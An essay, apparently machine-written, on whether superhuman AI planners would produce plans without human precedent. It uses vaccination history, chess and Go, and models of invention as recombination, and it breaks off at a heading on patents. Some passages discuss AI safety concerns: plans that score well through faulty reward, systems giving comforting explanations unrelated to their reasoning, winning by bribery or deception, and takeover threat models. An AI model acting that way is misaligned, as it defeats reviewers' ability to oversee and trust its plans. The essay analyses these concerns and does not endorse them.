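# Would Superhuman AI Planning Produce Plans Without Human Precedent?

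## What does it mean for a plan to have no human precedent?

A superhuman planner is an AI system that produces better plans than the best human experts in a domain, such as a board game, a drug trial or a public health campaign. Before people act on its plans, someone will usually want to review them, largely by comparing them with earlier cases. For example, a lender looks at how similar borrowers fared, and a transport ministry looks at what the last few railways cost. If a plan resembles nothing anyone has tried, the reviewer has to rely instead on the plan's reasoning, new tests, or trust in the planner.

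Project managers have turned the comparison into a formal method, reference class forecasting. The forecaster collects finished projects of the same type, works out how far their costs ran over, and raises the new project's budget to match. In *Reference class forecasting*, a review of 61 articles on the method, Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues give average overruns of 40% for rail projects, 96% for dams and 157% for Olympic Games. One study in the review found that the method beat rival forecasting techniques only when the past projects were similar enough to the new one. Nobody had built a fusion power plant, so a group of cost analysts proposed using non-fusion projects of similar novelty and complexity as the reference class. Those projects show how first attempts at difficult things tend to go, but they provide no information about fusion itself.

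The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies a similar logic to medical devices. A manufacturer can take the ordinary route if its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market, called the predicate. The FDA's *510(k) Submission Process* gives a goal of 90 days for a decision on this route. A device without a predicate can take a separate route, for which the FDA's *De Novo Classification Request* gives a goal of 150 days. On that route, the manufacturer has to weigh probable benefits against probable risks and supply bench tests and, where they apply, clinical data. Once the FDA grants the request, the device can serve as the predicate for later ones. A device without a precedent therefore needs more time and evidence, and most of that burden falls on the first applicant.

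A plan, as used here, is a set of actions that someone chooses in advance to reach a goal, together with the reasons for expecting the actions to reach it. A precedent is an earlier human case similar enough to a plan that its outcome is evidence about the plan. A reviewer must be able to find out that outcome. Edward Jenner is usually credited with smallpox vaccination because of his observations in 1796, but Breman (2021), in *Smallpox*, points out that John Fewster and Benjamin Jesty had noticed the protective effect of cowpox decades earlier. Because they did not write up and spread their observations, nobody judging Jenner's proposal could use them.

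### Four kinds of novelty

Plans can be new to different degrees, and it helps to rank them from the least novel to the most:

- A known plan is one that people already use. The planner carries it out faster, more cheaply or more thoroughly.
- A new combination puts known methods together in a way nobody has tried.
- A revalued option is one that people knew of and rejected, or never considered seriously, and that the planner judges good.
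- A new element is a component or principle that appears nowhere in human practice.

Recombination means making something new out of existing components, and is the opposite of introducing a new element.

The ranking draws partly on older work on creativity. In *Computer Models of Creativity*, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden (2009) distinguishes combinational creativity, which joins familiar ideas; exploratory creativity, which searches the possibilities that an accepted set of rules allows; and transformational creativity, which changes one of the rules. Her example of a transformation is Friedrich von Kekulé's proposal that benzene is a ring, at a time when chemists assumed organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms. Boden's scheme has no separate category for the revalued option, because it classifies ideas by how they arise. A reviewer also needs to know what experts already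 think of an idea, and an earlier rejection can matter a lot.

### One vaccination campaign, four ways

Suppose a health ministry asks a planner how to protect a poor rural region from an infectious disease, and a reviewer has to approve the answer. Smallpox eradication and the child health campaigns that followed provide a real example of each kind.

The known plan is mass vaccination against smallpox. The World Health Organization (WHO) first aimed to vaccinate at least 80% of each country's population, and a planner could propose the same thing with better routes and staffing. A reviewer could check that proposal against past campaigns. Breman (2021), in *Smallpox Eradication*, reports that each vaccination team in Guinea averaged 2,000 people a day over two years. The strategy worked in northern countries that monitored vaccine quality, but it failed in many of the places where smallpox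 was worst. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems*, which draws lessons from smallpox for malaria, cites a 1969 survey in Central Java. Vaccinators there had reached more than 95% of 23 million people, yet the region recorded over 1,700 cases that year, nearly all among the few they had missed. A planner that promised greater thoroughness would be trying to reach those people. The reviewer could learn from these precedents where mass vaccination fails, but not whether this planner would fix the problem.

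Togo tried a new combination when it delivered measles vaccine and insecticide-treated bed nets to households in a single campaign. *Cost-effectiveness analysis of insecticide-treated net distribution* describes it as the first campaign to do this on a national scale. A reviewer could have consulted randomised trials of the nets, the high coverage that measles campaigns had achieved, and smaller trials of the two together, including one in Ghana after which more than 90% of households owned a net but only 68% of people used one. The West and Central African programme of the 1960s, which gave smallpox and measles vaccines together after two years of field tests, was a looser precedent. But nobody could look up how the nets and the vaccinations would affect each other across a whole country. Handing out nets might have slowed the vaccinators down, or drawn in families who would otherwise have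 stayed at home. *Best practices for an insecticide-treated bed net distribution programme* later found no reports of harm to immunisation campaigns from adding nets, and a ministry proposing the pairing now would have a precedent for it.

Of the four, the revalued option is the most interesting for a reviewer. In 1967–1968, during the Biafran civil war, eastern Nigeria ran short of vaccine, and Bill Foege, a missionary working under contract to the US Centers for Disease Control, vaccinated only the families and close contacts of smallpox patients, and others at risk. The outbreaks died away. The smallpox eradication programme then focused on finding every case, isolating the patient and vaccinating the people nearby, a method called surveillance and containment, or ring vaccination. Breman writes that the programme "rediscovered" the method, which is a fair description because it had earlier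 precedents. Sharma, Sharma and Singh (2024), in *Etymologia*, trace it to the English town of Leicester, which introduced prompt notification, isolation and quarantine in 1877, and to Tripolitania in Libya, where a doctor named Dixon stopped an outbreak in 1946 by vaccinating in expanding rings because supplies were short.

So a reviewer in 1967 could have found cases with recorded outcomes, and those outcomes were good. The same search would have shown that the profession was committed to mass vaccination. Breman calls convincing the health authorities the "big hurdle" in India. For a revalued option, the record includes the settled judgement of experts, which counts against the plan. The reviewer then has to find out why experts passed over the option and whether their reasons hold. For smallpox, the reviewer could have checked some of the relevant facts. Patients have a visible rash,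 there are no symptomless carriers, and the disease spreads fairly slowly, mostly through face-to-face contact, so a search for visibly sick people finds the sources of infection.

Sometimes a single measurement can supply a missing precedent. Immunisation programmes have long refrigerated vaccines from factory to clinic and trained their staff to guard against heat. *Tools and approaches to ensure quality of vaccines throughout the cold chain* (Kartoglu and Milstien, 2014) describes how specialists realised, from about 2000 onwards, that vaccines tolerated heat better than they had thought and that freezing was the greater threat. Carrying vaccine without ice had always been an obvious idea, but the rules forbade it. Since October 2012 the meningitis vaccine MenAfriVac has been licensed for up to four days at up to 40°C. Benin's reviewers had little precedent for the practice. *A field based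 evaluation of adverse events following MenAfriVac* (Steffen, Tokplonou and colleagues, 2014) reports that the country's health ministry tried it in one of 34 districts to see whether side effects rose. They did not, according to *Innovations in vaccinology*, which compares the district with control areas.

The bifurcated needle, which Benjamin Rubin of Wyeth Laboratories invented, is a possible example of a new element. Its two prongs hold a drop of vaccine between them, and the vaccinator jabs the skin of the upper arm 15 times. No earlier campaign had used it, so a reviewer had no record to consult. But it was easy to test, because a successful first vaccination raises a pustule by about the seventh day, and vaccination with the needle succeeded more than 95% of the time. Whether the needle was a new element is debatable. Breman describes it as an adaptation of a sewing needle, and practitioners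 had been scratching smallpox material into skin for centuries. The needle is new if the elements of a plan are whole working instruments, but almost nothing in a plan is new if it is divided into small enough parts. Boden has the same difficulty distinguishing between exploring a set of rules and transforming it, because any change of rule, however trivial, permits something that was impossible before.

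The cowpox vaccine is a stronger candidate, since Jenner used one disease to prevent another. Some of its early opponents had no widely known case to reason from, so they reasoned from resemblance and feared that recipients would sprout cow-like growths.

The smallpox eradication programme was new in several ways. D. A. Henderson, who directed it at the WHO, argued in the interview *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox* that a heat-stable vaccine of assured potency and a better vaccination technique mattered even more than surveillance and containment. Labels such as "new combination" or "revalued option" therefore fit parts of a plan better than the whole, and a reviewer has to ask which part the plan's success depends on.

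### New, recognised, understood

People who call a machine's plan "alien" may mean that the plan is new, that an expert does not recognise it at first sight, or that an expert cannot follow it even after an explanation. A plan is recognisable if an expert can identify its parts and the reasons for them, and anyone who calls a plan recognisable needs to specify whether the expert can do this at first sight or only after an explanation.

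Whether a plan is new and whether people understand it are separate questions. The bifurcated needle was new, and virtually anyone could learn to use it in a few minutes. Some early inoculators followed an old, familiar practice of putting smallpox scabs into healthy people's noses, but they could not have explained it correctly because they didn't know that the disease enters through the airways. In Go, the program AlphaGo's Move 37 against the champion Lee Sedol baffled top players at first, but they came to admire it after the game. People can also understand a plan without agreeing with it. Indian officials easily understood ring vaccination, but many still had to be persuaded that it worked better than vaccinating everybody.

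Boden distinguishes ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that nobody in history has had before. A category between these two is useful to a reviewer, because a plan can be new to the reviewer, to the reviewer's profession, or to all recorded practice.

If the plan is new only to the reviewer, a search will turn up the precedents. Cantarelli and colleagues cite the planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg's claim that comparison with past projects helps most with this kind of novelty, when managers in a given place or organisation have never attempted such a project. They also describe a "uniqueness bias", the habit of insisting that one's project is different however closely it resembles earlier ones. Novelty to a profession is harder to check, since the relevant case may lie in another field or in an old journal. Dixon published the Tripolitania results in 1948, almost twenty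 years before the Nigerian shortage. An AI system trained on a very large written record may be able to cite such a case when the reviewer does not know of it, and the reviewer can then ask for it and check it. The reviewer has no precedent to look up only if the plan is new to all recorded practice.

### Two views of a superhuman planner's advantage

On one view, a superhuman planner would win through radically new strategies. Habit, teaching and limited memory have kept people to a small part of what is possible, and a system that searches more widely would find its best plans elsewhere. Those plans would often involve revalued options or new elements. In the Google DeepMind paper *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) compare the strategies human experts can understand to the area lit by a spotlight. They cite AlphaGo as evidence that systems trained by reinforcement learning (learning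 by trial and reward) will not stay inside it. A plan from outside the spotlight may be a good strategy that humans never discovered, or a bad one that scores well only because the scoring is faulty in unfamiliar situations. Farquhar and colleagues hold that people cannot in general be relied on to tell which.

The other view is that a superhuman planner's advantage would be faster and more thorough recombination. It would know the methods of every field, try far more combinations than a human team has time for, check each detail and carry out the plan without tiring. Its best plans would mostly be known plans or new combinations of known parts. Occasionally it would choose a known option that it rated more highly than people had, and it could explain why. An expert could recognise many of these plans immediately and the rest after an explanation. A reviewer could also consult the history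 of each part, although familiar parts do not guarantee that the whole plan will work.

Both views draw heavily on game-playing systems, some of the arguments relying on self-play, in which a system improves by playing against copies of itself. Moves that lead to wins become more likely in later games. A system trained only this way learns without human games, so nothing in the procedure ties it to human habits.

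In a game-playing system, a policy network gives each possible move a probability before the system searches through the replies that might follow. When developers train the network on records of human games, this probability estimates how likely a strong human player would be to choose the move. If a move with a very low probability turns out to be good, the low probability measures how far the machine has departed from human play.

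## Why would a stronger planner leave human practice behind, and why might it not?

This disagreement predates machines that could beat a world chess champion. In *Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) predicted that machines more intelligent than people would bring "a throwing-away of all the human rules". He distinguished weak superhumanity, a mind like ours that runs much faster, from strong superhumanity, which differs from us in more than speed. To show why speed might not be enough, he asked whether a dog's mind running at high speed for a thousand years would ever reach a human insight.

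A weakly superhuman planner would probably win by recombining existing methods faster and more thoroughly, while a strongly superhuman one might find plans that no person would. The dog comparison supports expecting radically new plans only if the gap between the planner and people is roughly like the gap between people and dogs. Unlike dogs, people can learn from explanations of things they would never have discovered, though nobody knows whether that ability has a limit.

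Each side has arguments that need no experiment. Setting them out as premises makes it easier to see where a reply bites.

### Arguments for plans without precedent

The simplest argument starts from how little people have tried.

1. People have tried or seriously considered only a small part of the plans open to them.
2. A stronger planner can search the rest.
3. Good plans lie throughout the whole range, including the part nobody has searched.
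4. So the best plan probably lies outside human practice.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), asserts the second premise in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone: "A powerful AI searches parts of the option space we don't". The main support for the third premise is historical. *Strong uncontainability* gives the example of a person in the tenth century who wants to cool a house. That person might build somewhere colder, or run a stream through the living room. An exact blueprint of an air conditioner would not help, because the machine relies on a relation between pressure and temperature that nobody then knew. The air conditioner would be a new element to people in the tenth century, and it would be surprising if ours were the first century with no such gaps in its knowledge.

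The third premise is the weak one because people have concentrated on areas where earlier plans worked, rather than sampling plans at random. The areas they know therefore probably contain more than their share of good plans. How much more depends on the domain. Chemists know enough chemistry to say that no planner will turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. Discoveries about human psychology have often been surprising, so a planner has much more room there to find something new.

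A related argument concerns options that people dropped too soon.

1. People discard many options at the outset because training, custom or fear of embarrassment rules them out.
2. Some of the discarded options are good.
3. A planner without those habits would examine them.
4. So a stronger planner will often choose plans that people have rejected.

This argument predicts revalued options. Hill and Blair (2025), in *Alien Oracles*, an article on military uses of AI, hold that self-play lets a system explore without human biases or historical precedents to constrain it. Their opening example, though, is a human plan. In 1863, during the American Civil War, General Ulysses S. Grant cut his army loose from its supply lines to attack Vicksburg from the rear. The doctrine of the time stressed secure supply lines and a safe base, and his subordinate William Tecumseh Sherman expected defeat. Vicksburg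 fell. A commenter on the post *The way AGI wins could look very stupid* suggests another reason why people miss good options: they often prefer a move that impresses onlookers to one that is more likely to win. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means a system with abilities as broad as a person's.)

But Grant was a person, so habit did not prevent humans from finding that plan. Habits also reflect earlier failures, and generals guarded their supply lines because armies without supplies starve. A planner that ignores a habit loses this information unless it can relearn it by trial and error. A program can do that in a game through self-play, because it can lose millions of times without harm. An army or a health ministry has no equally harmless way to learn.

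The best-known argument of this kind is about prediction. *Vingean uncertainty* quotes Vinge's account of trying to write about a human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected the story with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." *Vinge's Principle*, on the reference site Arbital, states the difficulty generally, with the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

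1. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's every move could play those moves themselves.
2. That person would then play at least as well as Deep Blue.
3. People do not play as well as Deep Blue.
4. So people cannot predict its every move.

The principle applies only where perfect play is out of reach. In tic-tac-toe, anyone who knows the basic strategy already plays perfectly, so no stronger player can exist.

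In *Expected Creative Surprises*, Yudkowsky uses a thought experiment to show that this kind of unpredictability differs from randomness. Yudkowsky, a weak chess player, imagines assigning a probability to every move that Kasparov might make in any position. A computer then picks its moves at random using those probabilities. Yudkowsky's expectations about the next move are the same for both opponents, yet he would easily beat the computer and lose badly to Kasparov. A move that Yudkowsky thought unlikely is probably a blunder if the computer makes it, but if Kasparov makes it, he has probably seen something that Yudkowsky missed.

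A strong player picks the move it thinks is most likely to win, so if it picks x over y, it rates x higher. An observer who had thought y clearly better, but who trusts the player's estimates more than their own, should conclude that they overrated y or underrated x. A random choice would not justify that conclusion. A text from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technology, applies the same reasoning to AlphaGo: if the program plays an unexpected move, the observer should revise their view of the moves before accusing it of a mistake.

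People can be sure of a result while knowing none of the steps. In *Belief in Intelligence*, on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky imagines a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. Yudkowsky cannot predict any of the friend's turns, but he confidently expects to arrive.

The argument is sound, but it only shows that an observer will fail to predict a stronger player's moves. Those moves may still have thousands of precedents. Other drivers make each turn on the way to the airport every day, and a beginner cannot predict a grandmaster's moves even when they come from an opening manual. Yudkowsky also predicts that Kasparov is more likely to open by advancing the king's pawn than the king's knight's pawn, and that he will not allow checkmate on the next move. A commenter on *Vinge's Principle* adds that a person with enough time could work through Deep Blue's calculations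 on paper, in which case the machine's advantage is speed.

A planner can also produce surprising plans without being strong. *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) points out that a program may search an area that people find difficult and still be less competent than they are. A reviewer also has to know what the planner is trying to achieve. The passenger trusts the friend because the passenger knows that the friend wants to reach the airport and can find the way. If a strong planner has a faulty goal, its surprising move may be a very effective step towards the wrong result.

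A plan might also lack precedent because it looks too silly to try, as *The way AGI wins could look very stupid* holds.

1. Machines that beat people usually do so by means that people can understand, although the moves look bad.
2. If a winning plan looked sensible, some group of people would already be trying it.
3. So the winning plans that nobody has tried mostly look foolish.
4. A planner that cares only about winning will choose one of them.

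The post's example begins with a phone call advertising free mayonnaise. A few simple steps later, the person who answered is in a mayonnaise cult, breaking into a military armoury in Mexico. People could attempt every step, but they haven't because the plan seems stupid. It would count as a revalued option, since nobody has considered it seriously.

The second premise assumes that people quickly take up every sensible plan, but ring vaccination had worked in Leicester and Tripolitania decades before the smallpox programme adopted it. One commenter on the post disputes the first premise, arguing that early chess engines played ugly moves because of their limitations and won because they could calculate further than any person, whereas later engines play elegantly. Another cites speedruns, in which players finish a video game as fast as possible, often in ways that look insane to a casual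 player. A third replies that such tricks usually take many attempts on a perfect copy of the game, which a planner acting in the world doesn't have. Most plans that look stupid are stupid, so a reviewer cannot assume that a foolish-looking plan has hidden strengths.

Hill and Blair go further and claim that the creativity of a machine's strategy is "inversely proportional to its immediate comprehensibility". Their reasoning is roughly this:

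1. Training rewards advanced systems for performance, and nothing in it requires their methods to make sense to people.
2. Commanders understand a plan through familiar principles, historical analogies and clear chains of cause and effect.
3. The more creative a strategy is, the less these aids apply to it.
4. So the most creative strategies will be the hardest to understand at the time of decision.

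They cite AlphaGo's Move 37 and the strategies of AlphaStar, a program that mastered the video game StarCraft II. They also doubt that explanations would help in wartime, because a system may give a comforting account that has little to do with how it reached its decision. They suggest instead acting on a recommendation only when several independently developed systems agree, much as artillery crews compare separately calculated firing data.

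Two games are too few to establish a proportion, and Hill and Blair measure neither creativity nor comprehensibility. The claim is also partly true by definition, because they treat creative judgements as non-obvious ones, and a non-obvious strategy is hard to recognise at first sight. Such a strategy may still be recognisable once explained, as Move 37 was. Sherman understood Grant's plan but disagreed with it because he thought it reckless.

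A commenter on *The way AGI wins could look very stupid*, citing work by Thomas Griffiths, gives a better reason to expect incomprehensible plans. People have limited time, computing power and means of communication, so they break problems into small parts. A machine with looser limits may produce plans that do not divide into parts small enough for a person to hold in mind. On this account, size and tangled structure make a plan hard to follow, so a very large combination of known methods could be as baffling as a plan with a new element.

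### Arguments for recognisable plans

On the other side, one argument starts from training data.

1. A system trained on human text learns to predict what people write, including how they reason and solve problems.
2. The readiest way to improve on those methods is to apply them faster, with fewer errors and in more combinations.
3. So its best plans will mostly be known plans or new combinations.

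In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, his 2022 reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano cautiously argues that AI may think in humanlike ways. He finds it plausible that AI systems will learn much of how to think by predicting people, because each prediction gets immediate feedback. Their scientific knowledge may come from explicit reasoning and inquiry that resembles human science. He thinks Yudkowsky is far too confident that AI will be alien, but calls the matter "very unclear". He adds that in almost every field of research, checking a proposal is much easier than producing it.

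In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky answers that words record only the surface of human thought. He thinks a system that learned only from that surface would probably remain weak, and one that became powerful would have developed something else underneath. He also rejects the point about checking, arguing that if people can foresee all the effects of a system's plan in some domain, the system must be much weaker than they are in that domain. This holds for foreseeing every effect, but a reviewer can often check the effects that matter most without foreseeing the rest. A simpler objection is that a system can start from human examples and still move beyond them, as AlphaGo did when it learned from human games and later played Move 37.

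Another argument relies on limits that bind any intelligence.

1. Every plan has to obey physical laws and cope with events that nobody can foresee.
2. People already know the laws that matter for most practical problems.
3. Beyond some point, extra intelligence improves predictions very little.
4. So the best plans will be better versions of the plans people already make.

In *What can superintelligent ANI tell us about superintelligent AGI?*, Ted Sanders suspects that anything a superintelligence built to produce energy would be something people had at least considered. (ANI is artificial narrow intelligence, a system that does one thing, such as play chess.) A superintelligence would still have to get its energy from the Sun, the Earth or the Moon, and physics would limit the efficiency of its engines as it limits ours. Sanders would expect it to develop a fusion power plant by taking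 the known ways of confining plasma, running imperfect simulations and choosing good experiments.

*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* supports the third premise on the grounds that the computation needed for exact simulation grows exponentially, while simplified models accumulate errors until the forecast is too vague to guide a decision. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, in *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, from the newsletter Understanding AI, emphasises trial and error, such as Thomas Edison's testing of 1,600 materials for a light-bulb filament.

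Physical laws limit results more tightly than they limit methods. The laws of thermodynamics already allowed air conditioners in the tenth century. Yudkowsky, commenting on Sanders's post, objects that chess, Sanders's main example, is a poor guide because it is closer to tic-tac-toe than to a war. He argues that weaker minds are at a greater disadvantage in more complicated and less familiar domains, and that modern Russia could easily defeat the whole eleventh-century world. Another commenter replies that the gains from intelligence might shrink faster in complicated domains. Russia would win with its factories and weapons, but 200 people with only modern knowledge might not. When Lee raised the problem of trial and error with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Bostrom answered that a smarter designer could choose designs that tolerate uncertainty, like Lego bricks that click into place without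 measurement. This weakens the third premise, because a planner that could pick plans that work under many conditions would not need to predict everything.

The third argument for recognisable plans takes its lesson from chess.

1. The rules of chess fix the legal moves and what counts as winning.
2. A superhuman program plays under the same rules, so its games are still chess, and experts can follow most of them.
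3. Many practical domains constrain a planner in a similar way.
4. So experts will be able to follow most superhuman plans.

Sanders observes that AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, controls the centre, protects its king and attacks weak points as people do, only more effectively and consistently. The third premise is plausible for some practical domains. A city exists for its residents, who have to be able to find their way around it, so a city design that nobody could understand would be a bad one.

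In other domains, a plan's success may not depend on whether people can understand it. Music could have an intricate structure and still sound like static to every human listener, so that nobody could tell a masterpiece from noise. If the best solutions to some practical problems are like this, experts will not understand them. Even in chess, some perfect endgame play has no explanation that a person could learn.

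A real game of chess can also be won in ways other than playing better moves. *Real is rich* gives examples such as bribing or drugging the opponent, or secretly switching the pieces. A novice can be sure that a chess program will not do these things because it can only output moves. A planner that acts through money, messages and machines has many more options, which makes the third premise much less secure.

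The last argument comes from the people who have to do the work.

1. People and institutions carry out most plans.
2. People can perform only steps that they know or can learn, and institutions allow only what their rules permit.
3. People seldom help unless they understand what they are doing and why.
4. So plans will consist of steps that people recognise.

Lee argues that turning an idea into a working invention takes a great deal of help. Institutions can provide that help, but they can also block a plan. According to *The way AGI wins could look very stupid*, a plan that used DNA as a stepping stone would quickly run into regulators.

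The conclusion is true of many plans, but it covers only their steps. People can do every step of the mayonnaise plan, but nobody who answered the phone would see where it led. The third premise is too strong, since Sherman carried out his part of a campaign he expected to fail. People can also learn new elements, as vaccinators learned to use the bifurcated needle in minutes. The argument doesn't apply when software or robots carry out the plan.

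### Can a system surpass the people it learned from?

Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI would wipe out humanity. On the book's website, they answer the question *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?* by pointing first to better execution. Deep Blue surpassed its programmers by considering how a chess game might go, as they did, but much more quickly and accurately. A system could likewise learn general reasoning skills from people and use them faster and with fewer mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares add that even a wholly novel insight is "built of mundane parts", and that a student may put a teacher's techniques to a use the teacher never thought of.

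Their other route lets an AI learn things its teacher did not know. In the late 1500s the astronomer Tycho Brahe recorded the positions of Mars, and Johannes Kepler later used the records to show that planets move in ellipses. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine training an AI on texts from before 1601 to predict each position Brahe wrote down. The training procedure, gradient descent, adjusts the system's internal numbers to reduce its errors. It would therefore strengthen any part that helped to work out how planets move, even though Brahe never worked this out himself.

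The account supports both answers, because better execution yields known plans while new uses of old techniques yield new combinations. In a later note, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that recent AI mathematics can be described as human techniques applied more consistently, more tenaciously or faster, and they count that as one way to surpass a teacher. The Brahe example allows for knowledge that no person had, which could support a new element. But Greek geometers had studied ellipses long before Kepler, so even his discovery applied a known curve to a new object, and astronomers could learn it. Accurate prediction also doesn't guarantee that a system has found the underlying law. Another note on the website mentions studies in which language models trained on orbital paths failed to apply Newton's mechanics.

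Yudkowsky and Soares refute the claim that a system trained on human data can never exceed human ability, but they leave open how far its plans would depart from human practice. If recombining existing elements can produce superhuman results, then a system's strength alone is not evidence that its plans contain new elements.

### What each view predicts

Researchers could test the two views by comparing increasingly strong systems in the same domain. They would keep only the plans that beat the best human plan, since weak systems also produce strange ones. Experts would search the record for precedents and classify each plan by the part its success depends on. Researchers would then compare the share of plans of each kind rather than the number, because a stronger system may produce more winning plans of every kind.

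| Kind of novelty | If stronger planners leave human practice behind | If stronger planners mostly recombine |
|---|---|---|
| Known plan | Share falls towards zero | Share stays substantial, especially where people fail through poor execution |
| New combination | Share rises at first, then falls | Largest share at most levels of strength |
| Revalued option | Share keeps rising | Share rises, then levels off |
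| New element | Rare in early systems, increasingly common in the strongest | About as rare as in the best human work |

If stronger planners leave human practice behind, experts should recognise a smaller share of plans as planners improve, even after a full explanation. But if planners mostly recombine existing human methods, the share that experts recognise after an explanation should stay high, even if they recognise fewer plans at first sight.

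Comparing domains would provide another test. A commenter on Sanders's post suggests ranking games by how many strategies they allow, from tic-tac-toe through chess to Go, and extrapolating to the real world. The share of revalued options and new elements should rise along that ranking if Yudkowsky is right about complicated domains, but stay low wherever people understand the constraints well if Sanders is right.

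Researchers could also compare systems that learned from human records with systems that learned only by self-play. If human methods shape what a system can find, the systems trained on human records should stay closer to human practice however strong they become. If the best plans differ from human ones, both groups should move away from human practice and towards each other. Both might instead converge on methods people already use, as Sanders says happened when AlphaZero rediscovered chess openings people had played for centuries. That would suggest that people had already found much of what was worth finding.

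## How much of human invention is recombination of known parts?

If stronger planners mostly recombine known parts, new elements should be about as rare in their plans as in the best human work. To test this prediction, we need to know how rare new elements are in human work. Economists have tried to measure this, mostly with patents, and they find that recombination is far more common than the invention of new parts, though how much more common depends on what counts as a part.

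The economist Joseph Schumpeter wrote in 1911 that new technologies arise as new combinations of existing ones, and Nelson (1959) remarked that a modern textile machine can be taken apart into "a heap of perfectly familiar machine elements". In *The structure of invention* (2007), the economist Brian Arthur explains why an invention's parts usually come from existing technologies. He defines a technology as a means to fulfil a human purpose. A jet engine's compressor, turbine and other assemblies each have their own job, so each is also a technology with its own components, and this layering sometimes goes five or six levels deep.

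Arthur accepts that some technologies are new. In his account, every technology also exploits some natural effect through what he calls a base principle. In radar, the effect is that radio waves bounce off metal, and the principle is to use the echoes to find aircraft. He calls a technology radically novel if it achieves a purpose by a principle that is new to that purpose. The turbojet qualifies because it replaced the piston engine and propeller with thrust from a gas turbine. James Watt's steam engine does not, since Watt only added a separate condenser to Thomas Newcomen's design. A principle that is new to one purpose may be familiar in another, so Arthur's radical novelty includes some new combinations as well as new elements. Arthur also observes that inventors sometimes start from an effect, usually a newly discovered one. A planner that introduced many new elements would therefore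 probably have to discover many new effects, which would require experiments as well as ingenuity.

### More combinations than anyone can test

Suppose a field has 1,000 known methods. They form 499,500 pairs and 166,167,000 triples. At 1,000 combinations a year, the field would need about 500 years to test every pair and about 166,000 years to test every triple.

Weitzman's *Recombinant Growth* (1998) builds a theory of economic growth on this kind of arithmetic. He modelled new ideas as combinations of old ones, similar to the crosses plant breeders make between existing varieties. He concluded that possible ideas are abundant, so growth is ultimately limited by our capacity to turn them into usable ones.

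An essay on such models, *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, works through an example. A society starts with 100 ideas, which make 4,950 pairs. If researchers test every pair and 1% prove useful, they gain 49 new ideas. The resulting 149 ideas make 11,026 pairs, of which 6,076 are untested, and testing these yields another 61 ideas. Each new idea can become part of later inventions, as the light bulb became part of desk lamps and headlights. By the fifth round there are 1.6 million combinations to test, and by the sixth there are 153 million. If each test cost $1 million, the entire US GDP of 2020 would have paid for 21 million tests. The number of ideas limits the society's progress in the early rounds, but from the sixth round onwards the limit is how many tests it can afford.

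A planner that tests much faster than people would loosen this limit, but only partly. If it worked 1,000 times as fast as the imaginary field above, it would finish the pairs in six months and the triples in 166 years. The combinations of four methods, about 41 billion of them, would take 41,000 years. A thousandfold increase in speed therefore lets the planner test combinations with roughly one more method. Some tests cannot go faster. A planner might simulate an electronic circuit in seconds, but a trial of bed nets still lasts a malaria season.

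So the planner would have to choose what to test, as people do. The essay quotes the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who held that sterile combinations never enter an inventor's mind. In *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2018) study how AI might help with this search. According to the essay, they argue that for every AI, however good, there is some number of components beyond which it cannot search all the combinations efficiently. That number need not be large, because if a combination can include any number of ideas, 266 ideas allow about as many combinations as there are atoms in the observable universe. The planner's judgement about what to skip would probably matter more than its speed.

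### How good is the best recipe?

In the worked example an idea is either useful or useless. Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, lets ideas differ in quality. He treats an idea as a recipe. A cook with N ingredients can include or leave out each one, which gives 2^N possible recipes, so 20 ingredients allow more than a million. Jones models the quality of each recipe as a random draw from a fixed distribution. Most recipes are bad, like "chicken ice cream", a comparison attributed to the economist George Akerlof. People use only the best recipe they have found for each purpose, so growth means finding a better one.

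Jones first calculates the chance that a new recipe beats the best so far. After K tests, the chance is about 1 in K, whatever the distribution of quality. Similarly, the longer a town has kept temperature records, the less likely today is to be its hottest day yet.

The distribution of recipe quality determines how large each improvement is. In a Pareto distribution, which economists call thick-tailed, recipes far better than the current best remain fairly common. The normal distribution (the bell curve) and the exponential distribution have thin tails, so outstanding recipes are extremely rare. If quality follows an exponential distribution, the best recipe improves with the logarithm of the number of tests, so going from a thousand tests to ten thousand adds as much quality as going from a million to ten million.

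An earlier model by the economist Samuel Kortum needed a Pareto distribution to produce steady exponential growth. Jones shows that a thin-tailed distribution is enough if the number of recipes grows fast enough. When the number of ingredients N grows by a constant percentage each year, the logarithm of the number of recipes, 2^N, grows by the same percentage. The quality of the best recipe grows at that rate if quality is exponentially distributed, and at half that rate if it is normally distributed.

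These formulas give a rough idea of what faster testing would be worth. Suppose people have evaluated a million recipes and a planner evaluates a billion. If each recipe is an independent draw, the planner will break the human record about seven times along the way, for any distribution. Its final advantage varies enormously:

| How quality is distributed | Planner's best recipe compared with the human best |
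|---|---|
| Normal | About a quarter better |
| Exponential | About 50% better |
| Pareto, where doubling the quality makes a recipe four times rarer | About 32 times as good |

Nobody knows which distribution real plans follow, and it may differ between domains. Jones favours thin tails because Kortum's model implies a constant flow of valuable new ideas, whereas the yearly numbers of patents, breakthrough patents and academic publications have risen substantially. If he is right, a planner would gain fairly little from testing more recipes made from the same ingredients, and more from drawing on a much larger stock of ingredients. But Jones assumes that sorting through the recipes takes no resources, as *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* points out. If every evaluation used resources, progress in his model would slow.

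Both models assume that invention is recombination, so they cannot be evidence that it is. For that, researchers have turned to patents.

### Two centuries of patents

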